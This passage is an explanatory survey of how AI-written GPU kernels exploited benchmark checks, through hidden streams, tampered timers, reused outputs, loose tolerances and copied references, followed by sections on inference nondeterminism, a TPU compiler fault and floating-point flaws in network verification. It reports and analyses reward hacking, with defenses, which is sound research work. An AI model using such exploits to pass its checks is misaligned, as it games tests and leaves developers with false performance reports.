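*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most widely used test of AI-written GPU programs. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. The model receives the PyTorch code and has to write a faster program for the same calculation, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. The test program runs both versions on the same random inputs, compares their outputs and times them. If the new program's output is right, its score is the PyTorch version's running time divided by its own, so a score of 2 means it ran twice as fast.

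The outputs can't be expected to match in every digit, because a new kernel may add numbers in a different order. The test therefore accepts an output y′ in place of the reference output y if every entry satisfies

|y − y′| ≤ t + t × |y′|,

where the tolerance t is 0.0001 for single precision and 0.01 for 16-bit formats.

The test times the program using the GPU's *streams*, which are queues of work. The main processor adds tasks to a stream without waiting for the GPU to finish them. The test places one marker in the main stream before the program's work and another after it, and the GPU records when it reaches each marker.

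Each part of this procedure makes an assumption about the platform or the task.

| Part of the test | Assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Correct outputs are much larger than t | If they are tiny, almost any tiny output passes |
| Random inputs | The inputs resemble those the program will meet in use | A shortcut that works only for positive numbers passes |
| Output memory | It does not already contain the answer | A program that computes nothing passes |
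| Time markers | All the work happens in the main stream, between the markers | Work in another stream appears to take no time |
| Repeated runs | Every run does the whole calculation | A program can return an earlier answer |
| Reference time | The reference runs as it would in practice | A program looks fast because the reference is needlessly slow |

### Sakana AI's correction

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that searched for fast GPU programs, called kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search in which language models, instead of random mutation, produce new kernels. The system tests these kernels and puts the better ones into the prompts for the next round. The paper reports a median speedup of 1.52-fold on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch. On the project's web page, Lange and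 colleagues also claimed speedups of up to 381-fold and 147-fold for two operations.

Outsiders tried the kernels and could not reproduce the claimed speedups. The company then added a correction to its report, crediting a Twitter user, main_horse, with helping to identify the problem. It wrote in the correction that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases", but gave no count. Its public statement, quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), instead used the phrase "in a number of cases". The company also wrote in the correction that it had made the test program more robust. A November 2025 copy of the web page still had the 381-fold and 147-fold figures and no correction.

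The correction doesn't explain the memory exploit either. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers, describes a mechanism that would fit. If the test reads a program's output from the same memory where the reference left its answer, a program that does nothing appears correct. Such a program exploits a real property of the platform, since memory normally keeps its contents until something overwrites them.

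Some KernelBench tasks still had loopholes after the test program was fixed. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran an improved system on 200 tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses the company's published archive of about 30,000 kernels for comparison, but first reviews the fastest kernel for each problem and moves on to the next fastest if that one exploits the test.

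### Work outside the timed stream

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write GPU programs, with the measured speedup as the reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 programs the model produced (32.8 percent) created extra streams to do their work. The GPU reached the marker that ended the timing in the main stream while the other streams were still busy, so the recorded time left out most of the calculation. The work was complete by the time the test compared the outputs, and the answers were correct. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the programs computed no faster than before.

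GPUs can work on several streams at once, and NVIDIA documents this, but the timer was written as if they did one thing at a time. The property was unmodeled only in the sense that the timer's design didn't account for it. Thompson's first tone-discriminator runs had a similar problem, because a small error in the integrator gave points to circuits that copied their input.

Training produced other exploits. Users of the published code discovered that some programs postponed the calculation until the correctness check, after the timing was over. Other programs reduced the size of the problem. Some stored an answer and returned it whenever a new input arrived at the same memory address. This should have failed, since the new input had a different correct answer, but in a few cases the two answers were close enough to fall within the check's tolerance.

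To fix the timer, Li and colleagues made the main stream wait for all the others before recording the end time. They also guarded against noisy measurements by running each candidate repeatedly for 30 minutes on a GPU running nothing else, and by requiring any speedup above threefold to recur within 10 percent on a second GPU of the same type. Testing on a second GPU can expose random fluctuations, but it would not have exposed the extra streams, because they work equally well on every copy of the chip.

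After these changes, the average speedup on the A100, the GPU used in training, was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. The same programs had a median speedup of 1.32 on the H100 and 1.18 on the RTX 3090, a consumer card. They kept working on other chips, unlike the oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved on one FPGA. A kernel is a program written in a documented language, so even one tuned to a particular GPU usually computes the same function on another.

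Reinforcement learning can amplify an exploit that a model at first produces only occasionally. *Kevin* (2025), which describes another model trained to write kernels, explains that weak models are especially prone to this because, when they can't write a correct kernel for a task, their only rewarded answers may be ones that cheat. Training then strongly reinforces those answers. In early experiments, a small model often copied the PyTorch reference or called it from inside its own program. A stronger starting model did this less, but it still left the most computationally intensive operations to PyTorch and rewrote only the easy ones.

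Copying the reference requires no knowledge of hardware or arithmetic. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes several exploits that also require none, such as calling the original operation and then passing its result through a custom kernel that only copies it.

### Wrong answers within the tolerance

A program can also pass by returning wrong but small numbers. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that an all-zero output passes 4 of the first 60 KernelBench tasks in a 16-bit format and 2 in single precision.

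One of these tasks is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The rows have 393,216 entries, so the average correct output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The 16-bit tolerance of 0.01 is about four thousand times as large.

Two generated kernels passed this task with wrong answers. One applied softmax separately to each block of 1,024 numbers, so every row added up to 384 instead of 1. It appeared to be 1.74 times as fast as the reference, and Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and appeared to be 283 times as fast. The researchers investigated it because no real program limited by how quickly the GPU can move data could be that fast.

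The model had not been trained to exploit the tolerance. The two kernels came from ordinary sampling, so they may have been faulty programs that the test failed to reject. But if a developer used the same test as a reward, training would reinforce such kernels just as it reinforced the extra streams.

Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring errors relative to the size of the correct output. An all-zero output then has an error of 100 percent, however small the correct numbers are. They also check how much of the output the program has written, and test properties that the answer must have, such as softmax rows summing to 1. Any one of the three checks would have caught both kernels.

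Enlarging benchmark tasks to improve timing can weaken a correctness check that uses a fixed tolerance. Many KernelBench tasks originally finished in a few microseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel could hide any difference in speed. The Stanford lab enlarged them to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. For softmax, longer rows mean smaller outputs, so a kernel that returns only zeros is more likely to fall within the tolerance.

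### Counting the exploits

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark NVIDIA published in March 2026, contains 235 kernel-writing problems drawn from 124 AI models. Teams of AI agents optimized solutions over several rounds and could build on earlier submissions in each round. Automatic checks and a language model judge rejected 589 submissions, 14.5 percent of the total, for exploiting the test.

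| Type of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | Rounding errors small enough to pass |
| Altered timers | 134 | 3.3% | Access to the test's own timing functions |
| Work outside the timed stream | 100 | 2.5% | The GPU's ability to run several streams at once |
| Reused outputs | 67 | 1.6% | Repetition of the same calculation during timing |
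| Other types | 29 | 0.7% | Mostly work on hidden threads, or work skipped after the first correct answer |

The 259 lower-precision submissions relied on numerics, and the 100 with extra streams relied on GPU scheduling. Together they make up 61 percent of the rejections. Altering a timer is plain tampering, because it would change the reported time on any hardware. Reusing an output mostly exploits the test's routine, although some programs recognized a repeated input by its memory address, which depends on how the platform assigns memory.

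CUDA can record a sequence of GPU work and replay it later. In one submission, the GPU did the calculation during the recording and produced the correct output, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing and finished almost instantly. A human programmer could make the same mistake, and the result alone does not show whether the agent intended it.

These counts include only what the checks caught, so the true number of exploits could be higher. They also depend on which techniques the benchmark's rules forbid, and especially on how the rules treat lower precision.

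### When lower precision is legitimate

Engineers routinely use fewer digits to make neural networks faster, but the rejected submissions did this on problems that asked for single precision. They calculated in a shorter format such as FP16 and converted the result back at the end, so the output had the requested format but larger errors.

It is difficult to set an error tolerance that rejects programs that compute in half precision but accepts honest single-precision ones. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reordering a sum of N numbers in single precision causes an error of about ε√N, where ε is roughly 10⁻⁷. For a million numbers the error is about 0.0001, and several such operations in a row can raise it to about 0.0006. Rounding a number near 1 to half precision causes an error of up to about 0.0005. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore accepts both kinds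 of program, while a tolerance of 0.0001 rejects some honest ones.

Tightening the tolerance can also distort the results. When Zhang and colleagues reduced it from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83 percent, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The kernels were the same, but the stricter check had removed tasks with long sums, on which GPT-5.5's kernels tended to be slow.

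NVIDIA's benchmark sets a tolerance for each problem by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25 percent margin. Because some problems do not need all 32 bits, it permits lower precision if the input and output formats match those in the problem and the errors stay within tight limits. The size of the errors therefore determines whether lower precision counts as an optimization or an exploit.

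A limit on numerical error doesn't fully determine whether a program is acceptable. Small errors in one kernel can matter in a larger system, just as rounding differences made the reinforcement-learning runs collapse. A user who asked for single precision may also need it for inputs the test didn't include. Lower precision is easiest to justify when the program's documentation states it and the user has agreed to it.

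Since the A100, NVIDIA's GPUs have offered TF32, a format with the same range as single precision but only 10 binary digits after the first. It can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast. A single PyTorch setting turns it on, but the KernelBench reference left it off. A generated program could therefore appear much faster just by using TF32, without a better kernel.

### Corrected baselines and hidden tests

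Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford turned TF32 on for the reference and added hidden tests. Each program had to handle the original inputs and the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They kept the dimensions the same because good kernels are often tailored to particular dimensions, and changing them would penalize a legitimate technique.

The evaluation covered seven models available in May 2026 and used the fastest correct program from five attempts at each task. GPT-5.5 did best. Its average speedup over PyTorch was 1.43 under the original procedure but 0.88 under the corrected one, which means its programs were slower than PyTorch on average.

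Most of the drop came from changing the reference. On sequences of operations, which often include matrix multiplication, turning on TF32 in the reference reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations the hidden tests had a larger effect, lowering the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the new reference lowered it to 0.90.

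The largest false speedup, 374-fold, was for ReLU, which changes only negative numbers. All the original test inputs were positive, so the correct output was the input itself. If an input had the dimensions used in the test, GPT-5.5's program returned it unchanged; otherwise it ran a proper kernel. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed the shortcut, which exploited the choice of test data, not a property of the hardware.

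Some of the models' kernels were useful despite the average of 0.88. GPT-5.5 beat the corrected reference on 53 percent of tasks, and a user could keep PyTorch for the rest. In BF16, where the reference already uses the GPU's fast matrix units, GPT-5.5's average speedup on sequences of operations was 1.63. The models also couldn't run their programs to improve them. Agarwal and colleagues later tested GPT-5.6 on single operations in BF16 against the fastest of three PyTorch versions, and confirmed speedups on 22 of 56 tasks, with a median of 1.235.

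Zhang and colleagues then had two language models review the 453 programs that were still faster than the reference. Both models flagged six of them. Inspection showed that two were only tailored to the task's dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues considered the other four genuine exploits.

One of the four relied on underflow. The task was to calculate cumulative products, in which each output is the product of all the inputs so far. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for single precision within about the first 150 of the 32,768 steps and rounds to zero. GPT-5.5's program filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped each row when the product reached zero, which made it 4.3 times as fast. In exact arithmetic, a product of positive numbers never reaches zero, so the program relied on the same limit of floating-point numbers as Foerster's digit-recognizing network.

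It is doubtful that this counts as an exploit. The program stops only after the product has reached zero, and multiplying zero by any ordinary number gives zero, so its output still matches PyTorch's unless a later input is infinite or undefined. One judge objected that it would give wrong answers for inputs of 1 or more, but larger inputs would only remove its speed advantage. GPT-5.5 wrote the program without testing it on a GPU, so it probably drew on general knowledge of floating-point arithmetic rather than finding the effect by trial and error, as Thompson's algorithm did.

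Another of the four was clearly wrong. It matched numbers with the wrong labels in a table of about a billion entries and then averaged the results. Because the test data were random, the wrong average was almost the same as the right one, and the program passed all the hidden tests.

More than four faulty programs probably remained. One judge alone flagged eight others, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance.

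### Defenses and how well they work

Current defenses try to enforce each of the test's assumptions or detect when it is violated. To protect its timing, NVIDIA's benchmark forbids extra streams, looks for hidden threads and checks that the timing functions are still the original ones. It also copies the inputs to new memory addresses before each run, so that a program cannot recognize them by address, and tests correctness several times with different random inputs. Forbidding extra streams rules out some legitimate programs, but Lin and colleagues accept this because most large kernels for language models gain little from extra streams.

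Changes in the GPU's clock speed can also distort timing measurements, so NVIDIA's benchmark fixes the clock at 1,500 MHz. Agarwal and colleagues once wrote their own timing routine, which paused between runs. The GPU slowed its clock during the pauses, which hid a real speedup and led them to withdraw it wrongly.

Another check uses the physical limits of the chip. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. According to the Stanford lab, an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second in BF16, so the multiplication needs at least

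137 × 10⁹ / (990 × 10¹²) seconds ≈ 0.138 milliseconds.

If a program appears to finish sooner than the limit allows, either the measurement is wrong or the program has not done all the work. This check catches implausible results such as the 283-fold speedup, even if nobody knows how the exploit works, but it does not catch modest false speedups, such as the softmax kernel that appeared 1.74 times as fast. Lin and colleagues point out that their limits ignore shortcuts that depend on input values, so a legitimate program could sometimes beat them.

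Some faults show up when a program runs twice on the same input. Wafer, a startup that works on AI-written kernels, describes a kernel that tried to use more of the GPU's fast memory than was available and read whatever data was left there. Wafer now requires repeated runs to produce bitwise identical outputs, which exposes the fault because the leftover data changes between runs. This check would miss a program that makes the same mistake every time, and it would reject legitimate kernels whose order of addition depends on which core finishes first.

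Language models can inspect code for exploits that fixed rules miss, but they make mistakes. Lange, Sun and colleagues tuned three such reviewers on sets of 30 kernels each. The reviewers for compilation, memory and numerical errors judged 82, 80 and 73 percent of kernels correctly. Guessing would give about 50 percent, since the sets were balanced.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each kernel inside the software that serves a complete language model, rather than in isolation. It measures how quickly the model produces text and how accurately it answers. The timer runs in a separate process that the kernel cannot access. Hiding work from the timer in another GPU stream no longer helps, because the model cannot continue until it has the result.

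The best evidence from actual use comes from public competitions in which people and AI agents wrote fast kernels for AMD GPUs. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues added a system that detects exploits using fixed rules, physical speed limits and a language-model judge. When the judge flags a new exploit with high confidence, the system turns the finding into a fixed rule, which takes less compute to apply.

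| | Submissions | Exploits | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before KernelGuard | 141,800 | 4,889 | 3.45% |
| With KernelGuard | 40,998 | 152 | 0.37% |

The rate fell by a factor of about nine over 32 days. Because this compares earlier submissions with later ones, rather than two groups at the same time, changes in the contests or their participants could explain part of the drop. The count also omits exploits that nobody recognized. The Stanford lab reports that new exploits, often harder to detect, keep appearing after it fixes the known ones, and it recommends that people inspect any program with a very high score.

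## One language model giving different answers on different hardware

Rounding also affects language models after training. A change in the type of chip, the number of chips or the number of other users' requests can make a model answer the same prompt differently, even with random sampling turned off. These differences are not examples of learned exploitation, because no optimizer selected them and no attacker planted them. They still show how much a test on one platform can miss.

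### How a rounding error changes a whole answer

A language model calculates its token probabilities from scores called *logits*, one for each token in its vocabulary. In *greedy decoding*, the program always picks the token with the highest score instead of picking one at random. Users select greedy decoding by setting the temperature parameter to zero. With exact arithmetic, the same prompt would then always produce the same answer.

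*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two BF16 runs that produced identical text up to a point where the next word could be "know" or "have".

| Next word | Probability in the first run | Probability in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". BF16 is coarse enough that a rounding error could explain a change of three percentage points. In the first run, the logit of "know" was higher than that of "have" by log(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them could make them equal.

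The program adds the chosen word to the text and predicts the next word from everything written so far. Once the two runs choose different words, they are continuing different texts, and they would probably keep diverging even if all later arithmetic were exact.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often such near-ties occur. They define the *margin* as the gap between the two highest logits. Moving to another chip changes a token only if it shifts the margin by more than the margin's original size. Over 2.6 million positions, the median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so changing chips would not alter the typical token. But about 1 percent of positions had a margin below 0.1, and in BF16 a change of GPU type shifted the margin by a median of 0.063.

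If each token has a probability p of changing, an answer of L tokens changes somewhere with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L.

For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x was roughly 0.1x, and only half of all shifts narrow the margin. The probability that a shift of 0.063 changes the token at a given position is therefore p ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or about 0.003. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the probability that at least one token changes is about 95 percent. Cooper and colleagues made the same calculation with their full data, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates they observed.

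The formula that turns logits into probabilities makes some tokens' probabilities much more sensitive to logit changes than others. A small change Δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)Δ. If Δ is 0.06, a probability of 50 percent moves by about 1.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99 percent moves by only about 0.06. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, saw this pattern when they ran prompts 50 times while varying the other prompts run alongside them. The logits varied by similar amounts at every probability, but the probabilities varied most when they were between about 20 and 80 percent.

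These variations were nearly the same size on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, and for models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' answers change more often because those models more often give their top tokens nearly equal probabilities or write longer answers. The variations also change the probabilities used in random sampling, so they affect users who leave it on.

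### A thousand identical requests

In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

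A server that received the same requests in the same batches would give identical answers. Cores finishing in an unpredictable order did not cause the differences, because language models normally run without the kernels in which that order affects the result.

However, users control only their own requests, and the batch size changes with everyone else's traffic. The order of additions changes with the batch size, so each answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. According to Thinking Machines, servers that use ordinary processors or Google's AI chips have the same problem.

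Cankaya found independent support for this explanation. Except in the few models that used kernels with an unpredictable order of operations, repeated runs were bitwise identical when the chip model, software versions, number format and number of GPUs were fixed. Changing the batch size usually changed the bits. This effect disappeared when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, presumably because a prompt that long uses the whole chip at any batch size.

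In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how traffic affected a language model's output on 1,319 school mathematics problems. They ran SGLang, a widely used inference program, with its standard settings and greedy decoding. They sent the problems 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 | 484 |
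| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 93.71%, 94.01% | 94.62%, 94.92% |

For each model, the highest and lowest accuracies differ by only four problems. Some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and these changes largely canceled out, so most of them don't show up in the accuracy.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

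A kernel is *batch-invariant* if it gives a bitwise identical result for the same input at any batch size. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers.

The simplest case is normalization, which rescales the numbers that represent each token. The kernel always processes all of a token's numbers on one core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines divided the work the same way for all batch sizes, and its kernel was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's library.

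The third operation, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens in the text. When a model writes one token at a time, the kernel often has to split the list of earlier tokens among several cores to use the whole chip. Standard kernels choose the number of parts according to how many cores are free. A list of 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250 in one batch and two parts of 500 in another, which changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines instead kept the size of the parts constant, so the same list always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232.

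With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into making the new kernels fast.

SGLang and vLLM later added batch-invariant modes. Xin and colleagues found that these took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, although some of the highest figures came from overloaded servers. Both modes use one conservative kernel for each operation. Many faster kernels are also batch-invariant, but the standard software switches between them as the batch changes. Detent chooses kernels in advance for a particular kind of traffic and keeps those choices fixed. It took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as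 the standard settings. The fixed choices may not suit the traffic if it changes, and in one test this made the server about four times slower.

Other methods keep the standard kernels and control their inputs. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch. In tests with batches of four, this added 5.4 to 6.9 percent to the running time, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens with the fast kernels, recomputes them with a fixed order of addition and discards any that don't match. Only requests that need repeatable answers have to go through this check.

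Some developers now design for batch invariance from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for training and inference and says they add minimal overhead.

A batch-invariant kernel does not necessarily give the same result on another type of chip. A model using one can give the same answer a thousand times on one GPU and consistently give a different answer on another, so repeating a test on one machine can't show how the model behaves elsewhere.

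### Twelve configurations and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, which varied the type of NVIDIA GPU (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The differences were largest for *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought before answering. The table gives results for one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with greedy decoding. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MATH500 is a set of 500 problems.

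| | BF16 | FP16 | Single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME 2024 | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME 2024 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, MATH500 | 2,774 tokens | 2,090 tokens | 139 tokens |
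| MATH500 problems with different text in some configurations | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first difference, MATH500 | Token 65 | Token 395 | Token 1,826 |

The often-quoted figure of 9 percent is a standard deviation on a 30-problem test, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, independent random attempts would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Changing the configuration therefore moved the score about as much as sampling new answers could. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point, although almost every answer differed somewhere. The experiment shows that scores are unstable, but not that any one configuration makes the model consistently worse.

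Yuan and colleagues recommend testing with either greedy decoding in single precision or many runs with random sampling. They also argue that rounding makes sampled scores less stable, but their evidence is weaker. On AIME 2024, with 64 samples per problem, scores for the same model had a standard deviation of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in single precision. Random sampling alone could cause a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rounding from chance.

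It is also unclear how batch size affects the amount of variation. Yuan and colleagues saw less variation with larger batches, while Fu and colleagues saw more. These may be different effects, because Yuan and colleagues compared different GPU types and counts at each batch size, while Fu and colleagues kept the hardware fixed and varied the other prompts in the batch.

A model's number format can change its answers even on the same hardware. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran six models in BF16 and FP16 on identical chips and got different text for 49 to 100 percent of prompts.

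Single precision takes roughly twice the memory and running time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores most weights in BF16 but converts them to single precision just before each multiplication. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full single precision, and with it, fewer than 3.4 percent of answers differed between configurations.

Cooper and colleagues compared LayerCast with ordinary BF16 on the A100, L40S and H100, using three models and four sets of problems. In BF16, the generated text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31 to 100 percent of problems. With LayerCast, the figure was at most 0.51 percent, but not zero in every test. Near-ties occur at every scale, so making the errors ten times smaller makes changes about ten times rarer but does not rule them out.

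Cooper and colleagues wrote matrix-multiplication kernels that add numbers in the same order on every GPU, to remove the differences themselves. The kernels use the ordinary arithmetic units, which follow the floating-point standard, instead of the special matrix units, whose rounding differs between GPU generations. The kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast and gave identical text in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set.

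In the remaining combination, the output for one of the 1,319 problems still differed. The attention kernel, which had not been replaced, gave a result on the H100 that was off by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the model's first layer. The difference grew through later layers and produced an exact tie between two tokens that did not occur on the other GPUs. This changed one token but not the final answer.

Some of the differences in the same experiments came from the date in the prompt. The standard prompt format for one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, includes the current date. When a set of runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of answers differed between GPUs solely because the date had changed. Cooper and colleagues had to hold the date constant before they could attribute any differences to the hardware.

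### A compiler fault hidden by an earlier fix

In the experiments described so far, the platforms computed slightly different but equally valid approximations, though platform differences can also cause errors. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Its September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse since early August. One arose from the way a compiler handled arithmetic on TPUs.

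The compiler fault affected the step that chooses the next token. Claude's software keeps only the most likely tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and then picks one of them at random. To find them, it has to sort the probabilities, which are spread over many chips because the model is too large for one.

The model calculated the probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU natively uses 32-bit numbers. To save time, the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, which its default settings allow. Operations that should have identified the same token as most likely then ran at different precisions and sometimes identified different ones, so the most likely token could disappear from the list.

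For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.503, which BF16 rounds to about 0.5039. If one operation records 0.5039 as the highest probability, and another uses the unrounded 0.503 to check which tokens reach it, the most likely token fails the check.

Anthropic's engineers first noticed missing tokens at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision. Late that month they released rewritten code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.

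But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. The software found the most likely tokens with a fast, approximate operation that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, although the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

The fault was hard to study because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. It also changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. The postmortem doesn't explain why. Perhaps the compiler optimizes neighboring operations together, so adding an instruction to record a value could change the machine code around it. Layzell's evolved NOT gate also depended on the oscilloscope he used to observe it, but the oscilloscope had been connected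 while the circuit evolved, and the circuit scored well because of it. The TPU fault only made answers worse and was not the product of selection.

Anthropic confirmed the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to two other models. The engineers withdrew the new code, replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, and moved some additional operations to 32-bit precision. They found that the exact operation was no longer much slower, so the fix reduced efficiency only slightly.

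### Why the evaluations missed it

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some answers by hand and tries it on a small group. These checks did not detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not affect the part that a benchmark scores.

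Anthropic also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. If a model solves 80 percent of a 500-problem benchmark, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A fault that spoils one answer in a hundred lowers the score by at most 1 point, which a single run can't distinguish from chance. A fault that occurs only at certain batch sizes is even harder to find, because tests at other batch sizes never trigger it.

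The three faults overlapped in time and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming assistant, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team evaluated Codex separately on each type of hardware and found slight performance problems on some older machines. User retention data gave some support to this finding, and OpenAI stopped using the machines. The report does not give the cause of the hardware problems, and the team found no single large fault that explained the complaints.

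Complaints about a model's quality may also have nothing to do with hardware. In 2026, users again reported worse answers from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes and says the software that runs the models was unaffected.

Accidental differences can affect safety tests as well. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examines whether batching changes a model's decision to refuse a request. It retests 55 cases in which earlier tests had suggested a change, so the results don't show how common such changes are. With vLLM's standard kernels, the verdict changed in 22 cases, all safety tests. With batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware and prompts, neither the verdict nor the text changed in any case. A developer who tested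 with batch-invariant kernels but served users with the standard ones would have missed all 22 changes.

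## Models altered to misbehave only on chosen hardware

A test covers only the inputs and platform it uses. Formal verification is meant to prove mathematically that a network behaves correctly for every input in some range, but most of these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Researchers have built networks that pass such verification and still misclassify images in floating-point arithmetic. Others have altered image classifiers and a language model to behave differently on different chips.

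### What a robustness proof promises

The property that researchers most often try to prove is *robustness*, which means that small changes to an image don't change the class the network assigns to it. A network is robust at an image x, for a distance ε, if

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Testing can't establish this, because there are too many images within the distance to try them all. A *verifier* is a program that analyzes all of them at once. It is *sound* if everything it declares robust is robust. A *complete* verifier can in principle settle every case, with either a proof or a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers are faster, but they overestimate how much the output can change, so they sometimes fail to prove a true property.

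Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested the complete verifier MIPVerify on networks that classify MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. In exact arithmetic, a network's scores change continuously as the image changes, so between an image that is robust and one that is not, there must be an image that is robust by an arbitrarily small margin. They looked for such borderline images by dimming ordinary ones, then searched nearby for an image that the network's actual program would classify differently because of rounding.

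The tests used 32 images from each of two collections and five ways of computing convolutions, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. Of the 320 combinations of image and method, 82 produced a counterexample to the verifier's claim.

| How the program computes convolutions | MNIST counterexamples (of 32) | CIFAR-10 counterexamples (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
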